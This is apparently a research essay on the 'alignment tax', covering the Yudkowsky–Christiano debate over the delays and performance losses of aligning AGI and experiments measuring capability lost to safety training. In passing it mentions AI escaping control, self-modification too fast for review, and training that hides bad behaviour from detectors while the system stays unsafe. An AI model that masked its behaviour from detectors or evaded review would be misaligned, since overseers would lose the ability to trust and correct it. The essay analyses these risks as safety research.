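In another case, the team decides that the system's parts depend on each other in too many ways to debug safely. The team can separate the parts by hand and give up end-to-end training, which Soares expects to take many months. Because this design restriction is discovered late, the team would have to rebuild what it already has, and it would lose whatever the old training method did better. The team could instead keep end-to-end training and retrain the system to be more modular, which would also take many months.

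The system might be able to fix some problems itself, but only by modifying itself in ways too fast or too obscure for people to review. The restriction is that it is not allowed to do so. Soares counts the result as redesign and retraining time, just as Yudkowsky did with self-improvement.

Delay is clearest in the case of an AI that outsiders can easily trick or blackmail into revealing its secrets. If the group's plan requires releasing the AI among hostile people, the group must harden it first, which Soares again estimates would take many months. The hardened AI could be as capable as the original. If the group instead changed its plan to avoid hostile people, it would be restricting how it used the AI.

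Soares intended the entries as alternatives, and he warned that they were neither complete nor representative. When he published them, he described the list as narrow and said that the real difficulty came earlier. He expected developers to face a mass of numbers they didn't understand. He thought their tools might show that the system aimed to kill everyone, but that they would have no idea how to change it. A team in that position doesn't know how many months it needs, and it may have no method that would work with any amount of time.

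### How long a lead?

According to the introduction to the published brainstorm, these expected delays mean that a highly safety-conscious group would need a large enough resource advantage to hope to reach AGI with more than a year of lead time. It would also need to keep its ideas secret and protect its code.

This is stricter than the Arbital minimum. DeepAI is a year from reckless self-improvement, so taking 50% longer would add six months. But a lead of exactly six months would leave no margin, and two of Soares's discoveries could use it up if each took "many months" to fix and the team found the second only after fixing the first.

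In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (November 2017), Yudkowsky thinks a good project needs a lead of at least a year over less cautious competitors, and he calls its resources "adequate" if it can get things done two years ahead of anyone else. In his main scenario, the project unavoidably spends at least a year with an AGI that it can't yet align well enough for the task the project has planned. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures and run the system at full power. He also describes a single worldwide project that could take ten or more extra years to ensure alignment, but dismisses it as unrealistic.

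Secrecy matters because a stolen system can end a lead immediately. Yudkowsky thought that even if only the main ideas leaked, rivals could use a tenth of the labour and less time to build an AGI that nobody could align. The Arbital comparison gives both projects the same ideas to isolate the cost of alignment, but in practice he wanted the careful project to stay ahead partly by keeping its ideas secret.

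A lead of a year or two would still not be enough for a team that had chosen the wrong kind of system. In the strategic background to its fundraiser, MIRI (2017) wrote that it did not expect developers to be able to align most kinds of AGI after building them without "long, multi-year delays". Developers would need to understand which problems each part of a system was solving and how the parts worked together, and change the system only in ways that preserved this understanding. MIRI therefore wanted researchers to work towards designs that could be aligned before anyone built AGI. The introduction to Soares's list similarly suggests that a developer would need to have spent the preceding years doing so.

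These demands make sense together. Suppose a careful developer has a two-year lead. It could align a design chosen for transparency in eighteen months, but the strongest opaque design would take five years, so only the transparent design fits within the lead. If the transparent design also took a year longer to make capable, however, the developer would need thirty months and would lose its lead. Restricting the design early can avoid a later delay, but only if the restriction doesn't add more time than it saves.

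Yudkowsky recognised this trade-off in *Six Dimensions*, where he wrote that alignment "severely constrains architecture" and that capability often trades off against transparency. That is why the careful project needed so many more resources than its rivals. MIRI's research aimed to find designs that were easier to understand and align. But in its strategy update, MIRI (2024) reported that its leaders had earlier lost too much hope in the programme begun in 2017 to keep focusing on it. On MIRI's own reasoning, that failure leaves developers with the longer delays, though it doesn't prove that alignable designs are out of reach.

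### Training runs and hand-written code

Much of Yudkowsky's Arbital page reads like advice to a software manager, discussing modules, function points and the approval of code changes. Developers of large neural networks write comparatively little of the system's behaviour by hand. They can change how a model behaves throughout by training it on new examples, without editing thousands of separate functions. If alignment is mostly another stage of training, like the three months of work that Leike described at OpenAI, the experience of NASA and OpenBSD may not apply.

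Soares's brainstorm contains the best reply, because DeepAI's system is itself trained end to end. Training saves the developers from writing the behaviour by hand, but nobody designed the resulting internal workings for inspection. Soares compares adding a feature to Twitter with adding it to a simple copy written in an afternoon. Changing the real Twitter is much harder because so much else already depends on how it works.

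He also distinguishes between removing a symptom and fixing its cause, which usually takes much longer. A team can keep correcting bad behaviour until its detectors stop going off and still have an unsafe system. So a short stage of safety training is good evidence of a low time cost only if it changes whatever produces the bad behaviour. If the training merely hides the behaviour, the team still has to do the slower work of fixing the cause.

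This reply shows how a trained system could take a long time to align, but it doesn't justify the 50% figure, which Yudkowsky based mainly on his sense of other kinds of engineering.

### Can AI do the slow part?

Another objection is that AI will do much of the alignment research. One commenter on *a note about differential technological development*, a LessWrong post about serial time, suggested that developers might at first need only a rough craft of alignment, good enough for roughly human-level AI. They could then use that AI to work out how to align the next system, and so on, as long as alignment stayed ahead of capability.

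The post uses a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so lets researchers complete all 900 person-years of parallel work.

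The numbers are invented. Another commenter objected that the post's examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can divide their work more easily, as the rapid technological progress of wartime suggests. Someone replied that this was true of engineering, but that alignment had not reached that stage. Researchers first had to work out how to achieve alignment even in principle, the reply argued, and after that a very large number of engineers could probably help at once.

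More AI researchers would face the same limit. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes useful research effort as limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers and other inputs or the ability to divide their work and recombine it. Its author thinks a lack of inputs has usually been the tighter limit, but that this could change if automation increases them very quickly.

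AI could also shorten the serial steps themselves. A single researcher who thinks five times as fast as a human could finish a 25-year chain of reasoning in five years, while a million extra researchers who think at human speed might not shorten it at all. Time spent waiting for a training run or a person's approval would shrink much less. Developers would also have to trust the AI's work, which Yudkowsky saw as a "chicken-and-egg" problem in Christiano's proposal.

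The careless project can use AI researchers too. Suppose it needs one year of serial work and three years of work that AI could do in parallel, while the careful project needs three years of serial work and the same three years of parallel work. If AI reduces the parallel work to almost nothing, the careless project's total falls from four years to one, and the careful project's from six to three. The delay is still two years, but the careful project now takes three times as long as the careless one instead of one and a half times. AI would narrow the gap only if it sped up the extra serial steps in alignment. One reader of the toy model asked how many serial steps remained in building unaligned AGI. The fewer there are, the less time the careful project has to finish its own.

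## Whether the two sides disagreed about the same cost

Christiano's claim about performance and Yudkowsky's claim about time can both be true, since a method that takes two extra years to develop may then involve no loss of performance for its users. If they had disagreed only because they had different costs in mind, somebody could have ended the argument by pointing this out.

Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI, tried to find the source of the disagreement by listing the intuitions behind each side's research. She called an AI system competitive if it was nearly as efficient as any other system people could build, which covers performance but sets no date. Her main question was which kind of AI researchers should try to align. Christiano wanted to align "messy" AI, such as a neural network that training has shaped in ways nobody designed. The MIRI researchers preferred "principled" AI,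 built on explicit theories of reasoning, and thought a project could use messy components only if it significantly restricted what those components could do. On her account, the two sides were arguing largely about a design restriction.

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that both sides were too optimistic about how capable an aligned system could be. Christiano hoped aligned AI could match unaligned AI using the same mainstream techniques, while MIRI hoped it could beat unaligned AI, to stop unaligned systems from rapidly improving themselves. Wei Dai expected aligned systems to be more complex, and so more expensive to design, write, maintain and secure. He thought they would probably take far more resources to build, but mentioned time only in a bracket, "(including time)", although Yudkowsky's whole argument for a lead depends on it.

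Wei Dai also objected to Christiano's approach to research. Christiano believed that nearly every technical problem is either tractable or impossible for a good reason, so researchers would either find a competitive method or learn why there wasn't one. Wei Dai thought it more likely that aligned systems would be possible but slower to build, for many messy reasons that never added up to an impossibility proof. Researchers who look only for a solution or such a proof could easily overlook this cost.

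### Two ways for an aligned project to succeed

The two sides also had different ideas of what an aligned system was for. A reply to Wei Dai from MIRI's side described a plan to build "the minimum AI system that is capable of stabilizing the overall strategic situation". People would then use the time gained to decide what to do with the future. Yudkowsky calls the decisive step a pivotal act, an action by an AI that prevents anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone.

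Christiano wanted aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage armed forces about as well as unaligned AI could. People who used it could then compete successfully with a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. He expected aligned systems to do this for as long as dangerous rivals existed, and he did not expect any single act to end the danger.

Under MIRI's plan, a project can give up any performance beyond what the pivotal act requires. Suppose the act requires a capability of 100. A careful project reaches 100 in March with a design that can never exceed 110, while a careless project reaches 100 in June and could go on to 1,000. The careful project succeeds despite its low ceiling. If it had needed four more months, it would have failed, even with a design that could have reached 1,000.

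In Christiano's picture, a permanent loss of performance is much more dangerous than a delay, because it can compound. Two groups might start with equal resources and reinvest what they earn. If the group with unaligned AI grows by 30% a year and the group with aligned AI by 20%, the second group's share of their combined resources falls from half to 31% after ten years and 17% after twenty. If aligned AI is instead just as productive but arrives six months late, the second group doesn't grow for those six months and then grows by 30% a year like its rival. Its share drops to about 47% and stays there.

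So a developer with MIRI's plan would gladly give up performance to save time, while one with Christiano's would often accept delay to keep performance. Each side could therefore neglect the cost that worried the other without being careless.

It also means that a zero performance cost would not have satisfied MIRI. In a later exchange, someone defending MIRI's view told Christiano to imagine that, five years after the invention of AGI, aligned systems were exactly as powerful as the best unaligned ones. This person argued that people would still have to carry out a pivotal act immediately or die, because attackers have the advantage over defenders. Christiano answered that people could develop defences against particular weapons, and that states could restrict access to others and eventually make stronger agreements. He also thought that if competitive alignment were solved, people deliberately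 causing trouble would be a bigger part of the problem than misaligned AI.

### How the speed of takeoff changes the price of delay

The choice between these plans depends heavily on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from being useful to being far more capable than people. A six-month delay costs little while the world changes slowly, and it can be decisive if AI makes everything grow much faster. If resources double every h months and the careful group starts d months late, its rival will be ahead by a factor of

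2^(d/h)

| Doubling time | Rival's advantage after a six-month delay |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.09 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

In the top row, a careful developer could survive the delay and catch up by being slightly more efficient. In the bottom row, the developer has effectively lost, and a small performance cost hardly affects the outcome.

Yudkowsky expected something closer to the bottom row. Christiano expected a more gradual takeoff, and *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) gives his reasons. He thought AI would improve itself by doing research and development much as people do, and would get better at it gradually. Long before any system could invent molecular nanotechnology and overpower humanity, he expected other systems either to have killed people in more ordinary ways or to have radically advanced human technology.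 He therefore thought aligned systems could reduce the danger a little at a time by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risks convincingly, and using up the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

A gradual takeoff weakens MIRI's plan in another way. One participant in the same discussions pointed out that if slightly weaker AI systems have already transformed the world, even a pivotal act requires a competitive system, because the weaker ones will have taken the easy gains. In the example above, the capability needed would rise every month instead of staying at 100 while the careful project got ready, and a design with a ceiling of 110 would soon be useless.

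Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, but he agreed with Yudkowsky that the world would probably go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years rather than decades, with a real chance of months. On that schedule, his side cannot treat a delay as minor. Yudkowsky moved somewhat towards a slower takeoff. In an online discussion in September 2021, he said that recent progress made it more plausible that AI would spend a while at interesting levels below superintelligence before any explosive self-improvement, though he didn't think it was clear that this would help.

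### What they told each other about time and computing power

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) contains Yudkowsky's objections to iterated amplification, with Christiano's replies between them. They come closest to comparing their costs directly in this exchange.

Yudkowsky used the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube to explain the time cost. Anyone can check that the program solves cubes, so a careless team can reward an AI for writing programs that pass that check. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A careful team would have to solve new basic problems before it could train an AI to meet that requirement. Yudkowsky didn't think this was unsolvable, but he thought that such difficulties would very plausibly add a total of two years to development.

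Christiano didn't dispute the two-year delay, but described how he hoped to solve the problem. A smarter overseer with some access to the weaker system's thinking would look for hidden side effects, and researchers would search for situations where the system was likely to behave badly. He considered both tasks hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. This is a good answer to doubts about whether the method can work, but a reader could accept all of it and still expect the careful team to finish two years late.

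Something similar happened in another exchange about the proposal. Yudkowsky understood Christiano to be allowing only about six months of extra serial work to stabilise a complicated recursive training scheme. He compared the scheme with generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks that learn by competing with each other, which researchers had not made stable within six months of inventing them. He wrote that even if the recursion could work, it would take time. In his reply, Christiano discussed whether researchers could train a model that never failed catastrophically, not how long that would take.

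On performance, Yudkowsky seemed more tolerant than Christiano. He could accept a scheme that made AI about 20 times slower, but not one that made it a million times slower, because he didn't believe a careful project could get that far ahead of its rivals. Christiano also rejected a millionfold slowdown, but he thought even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed". This difference fits their theories of success. A project that needs only one sufficient system can run it slowly on a great many computers, whereas a company that sells AI at ten times its competitors' costs would have few customers.

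The figures are rough. In the exchange about recursion, Yudkowsky asked for a solution that needed no more than ten times the computing power of careless projects. The 20-fold allowance also fits badly with his concern about time. If costs halve every year, as Christiano later estimated, they would take more than four years to fall by a factor of 20. A project with a two-year lead couldn't wait that long, so it would also need to be much richer than its rivals.

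Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same costs in mind when they discussed the millionfold slowdown, and they agreed that it would be unacceptable. The slowdown came from an idea Christiano had suggested for finding a system that faithfully predicts what a person would do. A developer would train a million varied predictors, compare their answers, and test them against a real person whenever they disagreed. Yudkowsky calculated that removing the dishonest predictors might take 14 million tests, each requiring a person to think for a day. That is about 38,000 years of human work, although it is mostly a development cost, since many people could do it in parallel. Christiano thought that a clever procedure would need only a small, fixed number of tests for each bad predictor. He had already become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons and turned to different approaches.

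Christiano also gave estimates of time in December 2022, when he told Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company working on alignment, how long he expected concern about the risks to delay AI. He guessed three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical scenario where things were going badly. He thought institutions and politics would make a longer slowdown difficult. So the delay he thought developers might accept was about as long as the one Yudkowsky had predicted in 2018. If the leading developers all waited two years and alignment took no longer than that, both forecasts could come true without disaster.

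The two sides did disagree about the time cost. Christiano expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research in general, it could also greatly speed up alignment work, though he acknowledged that this wouldn't make the problem go away.

### A restriction both sides thought expensive

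The two sides' views on design restrictions are the clearest evidence that they were not simply measuring the same cost in different units. Christiano's standard of competitiveness rules out such restrictions, while the MIRI researchers believed that a safe project would need them.

In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano called giving up large-scale machine learning a "very serious handicap", and said he would consider it only once he was quite pessimistic about solving the problems of his own approach. He wasn't sure whether trying to beat Google to AGI without large-scale machine learning was more or less promising than trying to prove that P ≠ NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

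MIRI's position was less extreme than that comparison suggests. According to a commenter's summary, Soares expected that an aligned AGI, if anyone built one, would combine ordinary machine learning with components that looked quite different. Such a project would still have to do without some of its rivals' methods, which is partly why MIRI wanted a large lead. Christiano looked for a method that would avoid that cost. The two sides were talking about the same cost but disagreed about whether anyone could build aligned AI without it.

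A similar dispute concerned AI that learns to imitate human reasoning. If developers can follow such reasoning, they may be able to supervise it, but a system trained only to get results might perform better. Yudkowsky was fairly confident that imitation couldn't produce powerful systems, because too much human thinking can't be observed. Christiano found this plausible but not obvious. He thought five years of progress in language models had moved the odds of imitation being economically competitive to something like 50-50. Both men were estimating how much performance developers would lose by training systems in a more transparent way.

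### Whether alignment was possible at any price

Yudkowsky mainly objected that iterated amplification wouldn't produce an aligned system however much a developer spent. He compared the scheme's many AI copies to a vast bureaucracy whose members each work for a single day and see only their own small task. Even complete honesty among the members would give no protection if the bureaucracy designed something that none of them understood, because none of them could tell whether it was harmful.

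His test case was a technique for training neural networks that requires calculus. He asked how a series of assistants, each able to learn algebra in a day but nothing more advanced, could invent that technique. They might carry out instructions that amounted to running a much smarter AI, but that AI would not inherit their good intentions.

Christiano accepted that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He believed that misalignment arises from particular kinds of optimisation, and hoped to combine weak agents in ways that made them more capable without introducing misalignment. He said his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether people can break difficult thinking into small pieces, and hoped they could find simple tasks to test this. Yudkowsky concluded that, even with unlimited extra time and computing power, the scheme could not yield an aligned powerful AI unless its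 developers already had an aligned superintelligence.

By 2021, Yudkowsky was pessimistic about much more than Christiano's proposal. In the September discussion he said that the first developer of AGI would have between three months and two years before someone else built one and destroyed the world, and that aligning a sufficiently powerful system in that time was too hard. He said success would take a miracle, and that even then developers would need time to turn the miracle into a working system. He therefore saw the time cost as an additional problem that would remain after somebody had made alignment possible.

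In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would settle for a powerful system that completed one pivotal engineering task without killing practically everyone. He wasn't asking for proofs or for an AI with perfect human values, but he thought existing techniques were not on course to achieve even this lesser goal. A careful developer with that forecast has no reason to compare a two-year delay with a tenfold slowdown, since neither would produce a safe system.

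Christiano replied that Yudkowsky had no good basis for so much confidence. Society had spent very little effort on alignment, and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He therefore saw MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, as weak evidence that nobody could. Christiano also accused Yudkowsky of sliding from doubting that a problem was easy to doubting that anyone could solve it.

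He was right that a few failed attempts are weak evidence about whether a solution exists, but developers would also need the solution in time. Yudkowsky's claim in the 2021 discussion was mostly about this time limit, since he doubted that anyone could align AGI within the time available. Some of the apparent dispute about feasibility is therefore a dispute about a very large time cost.

Yudkowsky stressed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, when failure would be fatal. Christiano agreed but argued that they could first learn a great deal from weaker systems, toy models and ordinary trial and error. If he is right, researchers could do much of the slow work before it would delay anyone, unless the dangerous problems appear only in very capable systems.

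### How much of the argument was a misunderstanding

| Point at issue | Christiano | MIRI's side | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would alignment add two years? | Explained how a method might work | Very plausibly, even if the problems are solvable | Different cost |
| Is it enough to match unaligned AI? | Largely, if people can keep up the match | No, because somebody must stop the other projects | Different cost |
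| How large a slowdown is acceptable? | Even ten times is nearly hopeless | Ten or 20 times might be acceptable | Same cost: performance |
| Can AI speed up alignment research in time? | Probably by a lot | Doubtful | Same cost: time |
| Can a project do without the strongest techniques? | Only at a very high price | It must, and needs a lead to afford it | Same cost: design restriction |
| Can many weak aligned agents form a strong aligned one? | Perhaps, and experiments could help settle it | Not without an aligned superintelligence to start with | Feasibility |
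| Could existing techniques produce a safe AGI? | Not without much iteration, but nobody knows how hard it is | They are not on course to | Feasibility |

The two sides did address different questions, most obviously in 2018, when Yudkowsky estimated delays and Christiano responded with reasons to think a method could work.

But clearing this up wouldn't have ended the argument. Suppose somebody had proved in 2018 that alignment would take exactly two extra years and then cost nothing. Christiano would have had the method he was looking for, but would still have needed a way to get the two extra years. The proof would have been much better news than Yudkowsky expected, because he doubted that any such method existed. In the exchange about pivotal acts, Christiano said the core issue was Yudkowsky's deep scepticism about competitive alignment, and the record mostly supports him. Although the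 two men's figures weren't comparable because they referred to different costs, their disagreement about what researchers should do came from their different views on feasibility.

### From a lead to a halt

MIRI no longer expects a careful project to win by staying ahead. It began shifting its focus to policy and public communication in mid-2023 and announced the change in early 2024. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and favours an international halt to frontier development. Countries would first build what the team calls an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. Yudkowsky and Soares also argued for a halt that year, in a book for general readers.

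Of the team's four scenarios, a project led by the US government is the closest to the old idea of a safe lead. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them, keep its AI from escaping control, and turn its technical advantage into a decisive one. The team considers this scenario unacceptably dangerous, with high risks of war, a lasting authoritarian regime, and loss of control of AI.

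Estimates of the time cost help explain the change. Relying on a lead of a year or two makes sense if alignment adds no more time than that. The governance team thinks it could take decades of dedicated research to reach the understanding needed to resume safely, and no developer is decades ahead of its rivals. Only an agreement under which everyone waits could allow for a delay that long.

Yudkowsky had dismissed much weaker measures in 2021. When somebody in the September discussion suggested stirring up public fear of AI research, he asked what a delay of three months or two years would achieve if everyone died at the end of it. He also thought the world would never shut down progress in computing. The halt that MIRI's team now favours has no fixed end, so his first objection doesn't apply to it, but it depends on the international cooperation that he then thought unrealistic. Christiano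 also described a ban on building powerful AI as a difficult policy problem, of a kind that countries have often failed to solve even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller.

A halt would spread the time cost across everyone without removing it. The governance team lists the longer wait for AI's benefits among the drawbacks. Waiting also wouldn't guarantee a competitive method. If researchers used the time to develop an aligned system that ran ten times slower than an unaligned one, governments would have to keep unaligned systems illegal after the halt, or Christiano's problem would return.

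## Experiments on capability lost to alignment training

Researchers can test one part of this argument, the performance cost, on existing models. They score a model on a set of benchmarks, train it to behave better, and score it on the same benchmarks again. The performance cost is the drop in score. The architecture and pretraining stay the same, so the loss must come from the new training.

It is harder to say how much a given drop matters. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike proposed converting the loss into extra inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. If the aligned model needs T% more compute to regain the old score, the alignment tax is T%. One way to spend the extra compute is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and a person or program picks the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 to match the old score uses twice the compute,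 so its tax is 100%.

Leike's next example contains a small mistake. He calculates that a model needing best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks has a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. But the unaligned model would also generate one answer for each of those tasks, so only three of the four answers are extra. Over 100 tasks, the aligned model generates 90 + 40 = 130 answers instead of 100, a tax of 30%. His first example does exclude the original answer, giving best-of-2 a tax of 100% rather than 200%.

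How much extra compute makes up for a performance loss depends on how reliably correct answers can be identified. Suppose the unaligned model solves 75% of a set of problems and the aligned model solves 50%. If the problems are equally hard and a checker always recognises a correct solution, two attempts by the aligned model succeed with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Making up the 25-point loss therefore takes twice the compute, a tax of 100%. Without a checker, the second attempt may not help. If the aligned model always refuses to answer a question, no amount of extra compute will produce the answer.

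How large a tax in this unit is acceptable depends on what the model is used for. Leike thought even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model. But if AI systems were doing alignment research that would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost of that research to only 11% of the development cost.

### Early results on language models

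Askell and colleagues (2021) studied a mild form of alignment, a prompt that encourages a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. According to Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, large models lost little performance as a result. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt reduced performance by an amount that didn't depend on the model's size. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly, larger models with the prompt were more accurate. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so a developer can undo any loss by deleting the prompt.

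When OpenAI used human feedback to train the first version of InstructGPT, released in 2022, the model got worse at some standard question-answering and translation benchmarks. According to Leike, OpenAI then mixed pretraining data into the new training, which removed most of the loss but not all of it. Raters still preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the much larger raw GPT-3. These results are compatible because translation benchmarks measure translation ability, while raters judge whether the model did what the user wanted.

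Bai and colleagues (2022) found that the effect depended on model size. In Canale's summary, training on human feedback lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion. The tests were zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt, so part of the gain may have come from the models getting better at understanding what a question asked for. Models that have only been pretrained do this badly, but a rival's unaligned product would have this skill too.

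Lin and colleagues looked at why the losses occur. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* credits them with the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax, in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. The pattern resembled forgetting, as if the model had overwritten old skills while learning new behaviour. Of the remedies they compared, the best was to merge the models from before and after the training. In its simplest form, this means averaging their weights:

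θ_merged = w × θ_before + (1 − w) × θ_after

A larger w preserves more of the old skills but also more of the old behaviour. A slight loss of capability remained even with the better methods.

Results from InstructGPT and Lin's merged models suggest that much of the early capability loss was a side effect of the training procedure. If good behaviour and translation had competed directly, mixing the model's old training data back into training would not have recovered most of the lost performance.

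### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have proved easier to damage. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, to reason. They fine-tuned copies of it on two sets of 1,000 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, making five passes through each set. Huang's team built the first set, DirectRefusal, in which each example has a short, fixed passage of thinking followed by a refusal. The second came from SafeChain, an existing dataset whose examples contain long chains of thought.

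The team tested each copy on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). It also gave each copy 1,000 harmful prompts that were not in the training data and used another model to count the harmful answers.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.20% | 40.76% | 16.70% |
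| s1.1-32B | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.60% | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.80% | 32.49% | 0.80% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.40% | 56.31% | 30.80% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the average score by 31 points, which erased the entire gain from reasoning training and left the copy below the ordinary model. SafeChain halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered the score by only seven points. Its creators had reported that it could improve reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang's team found no such improvement.

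The difference looks even larger in Leike's unit. If all the questions were equally hard and a checker could always spot a correct answer, the DirectRefusal copy would need about 2.6 attempts per question to recover the old average, a tax of roughly 160%. The SafeChain copy would need about 1.3, a tax of roughly 30%. The true figures would be higher, because real questions vary in difficulty and extra attempts help least with those the model can hardly ever solve.

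SafeChain left the model much less safe, though, so it doesn't necessarily have the lower alignment tax. The experiment doesn't show how much capability the model would have lost if more SafeChain training had cut harmful answers to 0.8%. Canale proposes measuring the tax at a fixed level of safety, which would make such methods comparable.

The results also varied between reasoning models. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two others made from the same ordinary model, using only GPQA to measure capability. After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost one point, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost eight points and became no safer, as its rate of harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%. The team suspected that the first model lost so little because SafeChain's examples came from a closely related model and so resembled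 what it would have written anyway.

The baseline here is better than the raw GPT-3 that OpenAI used, because s1.1-32B could already follow instructions and reason. But the safety training was crude, consisting entirely of refusals with no mathematics or science to maintain the model's skills. Training on DirectRefusal also taught the model to think briefly, although its scores depend on thinking at length. The main results don't include a copy trained to give short answers to harmless questions, so they don't show how much of the damage came from the refusals themselves.

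Huang's team wrote only that the trade-off seemed unavoidable in the pipeline it studied, where safety training comes last. The team also quoted DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, which describes a final stage meant to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while refining reasoning.

### Attempts to remove the loss

Much of the work since then has tried to reduce the capability lost to safety training. One approach is to protect the parts of the model that matter for other tasks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method called RPSA, which freezes the parameters most important for reasoning and trains the rest of the model to refuse.

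*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses orthogonal gradient projection, which restricts the direction of the changes instead. Let d be the change that safety training would make to the weights, and g the direction in which the model's error on general material rises fastest. In the simplest version of the method, the developer removes the part of d that lies along g:

d′ = d − [(d · g) / (g · g)] g

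The new change d′ is at right angles to g, so a very small step along it leaves the general error unchanged. Larger steps can still increase that error because the calculation is only a first-order approximation, and its inaccuracies could build up over many steps.

Other researchers change the training examples. Huang's suspicion about SafeChain suggests that safety data should resemble the model's own reasoning, and distribution-grounded refinement, as its name implies, also starts from the distribution of the data. Researchers agree less about how long the examples should be. The same 2026 paper cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which shorter chains of thought balanced safety and reasoning better, but the short examples in DirectRefusal did the most damage. Length may matter less than whether the short reasoning addresses the request or repeats the same fixed passage every time.

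*SAVeR²* (2026) replaces most of the imitation with reinforcement learning. The model first learns to consider safety in its reasoning. To improve safety without losing general ability, the developers then select moderately difficult examples and reward the model for answers that a program can verify. The paper measures the tax as the drop in reasoning score over this training, so a method has no tax by this measure if the score doesn't fall. But suppose a model's score rises from 60 to 62 during safety training that includes some reasoning practice. If the same amount of training without the safety examples would have raised it to 66, the developer has given up four points that this measure doesn't count. The fairer comparison is with a second model that gets equally good training for everything except safety.

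When alignment begins during pretraining, there is no finished model to score beforehand, so researchers have to compare the result with a model trained without the alignment method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic data intended to improve alignment to the pretraining text. This requires no new architecture or algorithm, and the authors report a marginal effect on general capabilities that they hope to remove with minor changes. They count both lost performance and the difficulty of adopting a method as part of its tax. By that definition, a technique that did not lower benchmark scores but forced a developer to rebuild its training system would have a high tax.

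*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the evaluation literature, concludes that the trade-off between safety and usefulness appears under particular training and evaluation protocols, and that researchers should measure both together without assuming a loss is unavoidable. The experiments support that view. The same starting model lost seven points or 31 depending on which thousand examples it was trained on, and OpenAI recovered most of InstructGPT's loss by changing the mix of training data. These results are good evidence for the low-tax thesis as it applies to training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

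### The cost of correcting larger models

Christiano's standard also required alignment's share of the budget to fall as systems become more powerful. Canale tests something close to this by fixing the level of safety and measuring how much training a model needs to reach it. If N is the size of the model, the burden B is

B(N) = a × N^α

where a and α are constants that depend on the risk and the method. If the overall budget grows in proportion to N, the share spent on safety falls when α is below 1 and rises when it is above 1.

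The first test reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had trained classifiers, mainly for spam detection, to resist an automated attack. The classifiers came in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The target was to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% without lowering accuracy on ordinary messages by more than two points. The compute needed to reach it grew as N^0.60, so its share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This result passes Christiano's test over this range of sizes, though the smaller models had a different training schedule, which may have exaggerated the trend. With a weaker training method, no model reached the target.

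In the second test, Canale used the same corrective training on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, could fall by at most two points.

| What the training had to achieve | Growth of the compute needed |
|---|---|
| False answers on at most 10% of TruthfulQA items | N^−0.05 |
| Risky answers to at most 5% of questions about matters such as power-seeking and survival | N^0.48 |
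| Agreement with a user's stated view in at most 55% of cases, where 50% is the reference level | N^0.89, too uncertain to classify |

Correcting a false answer took about as much compute in a large model as in a small one. The result for risky answers is also encouraging, but the compute needed for both kinds of correction grew more steeply among the larger models, with local exponents approaching 1. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and a model that chooses the cautious answer about seeking power may act differently when it has power.

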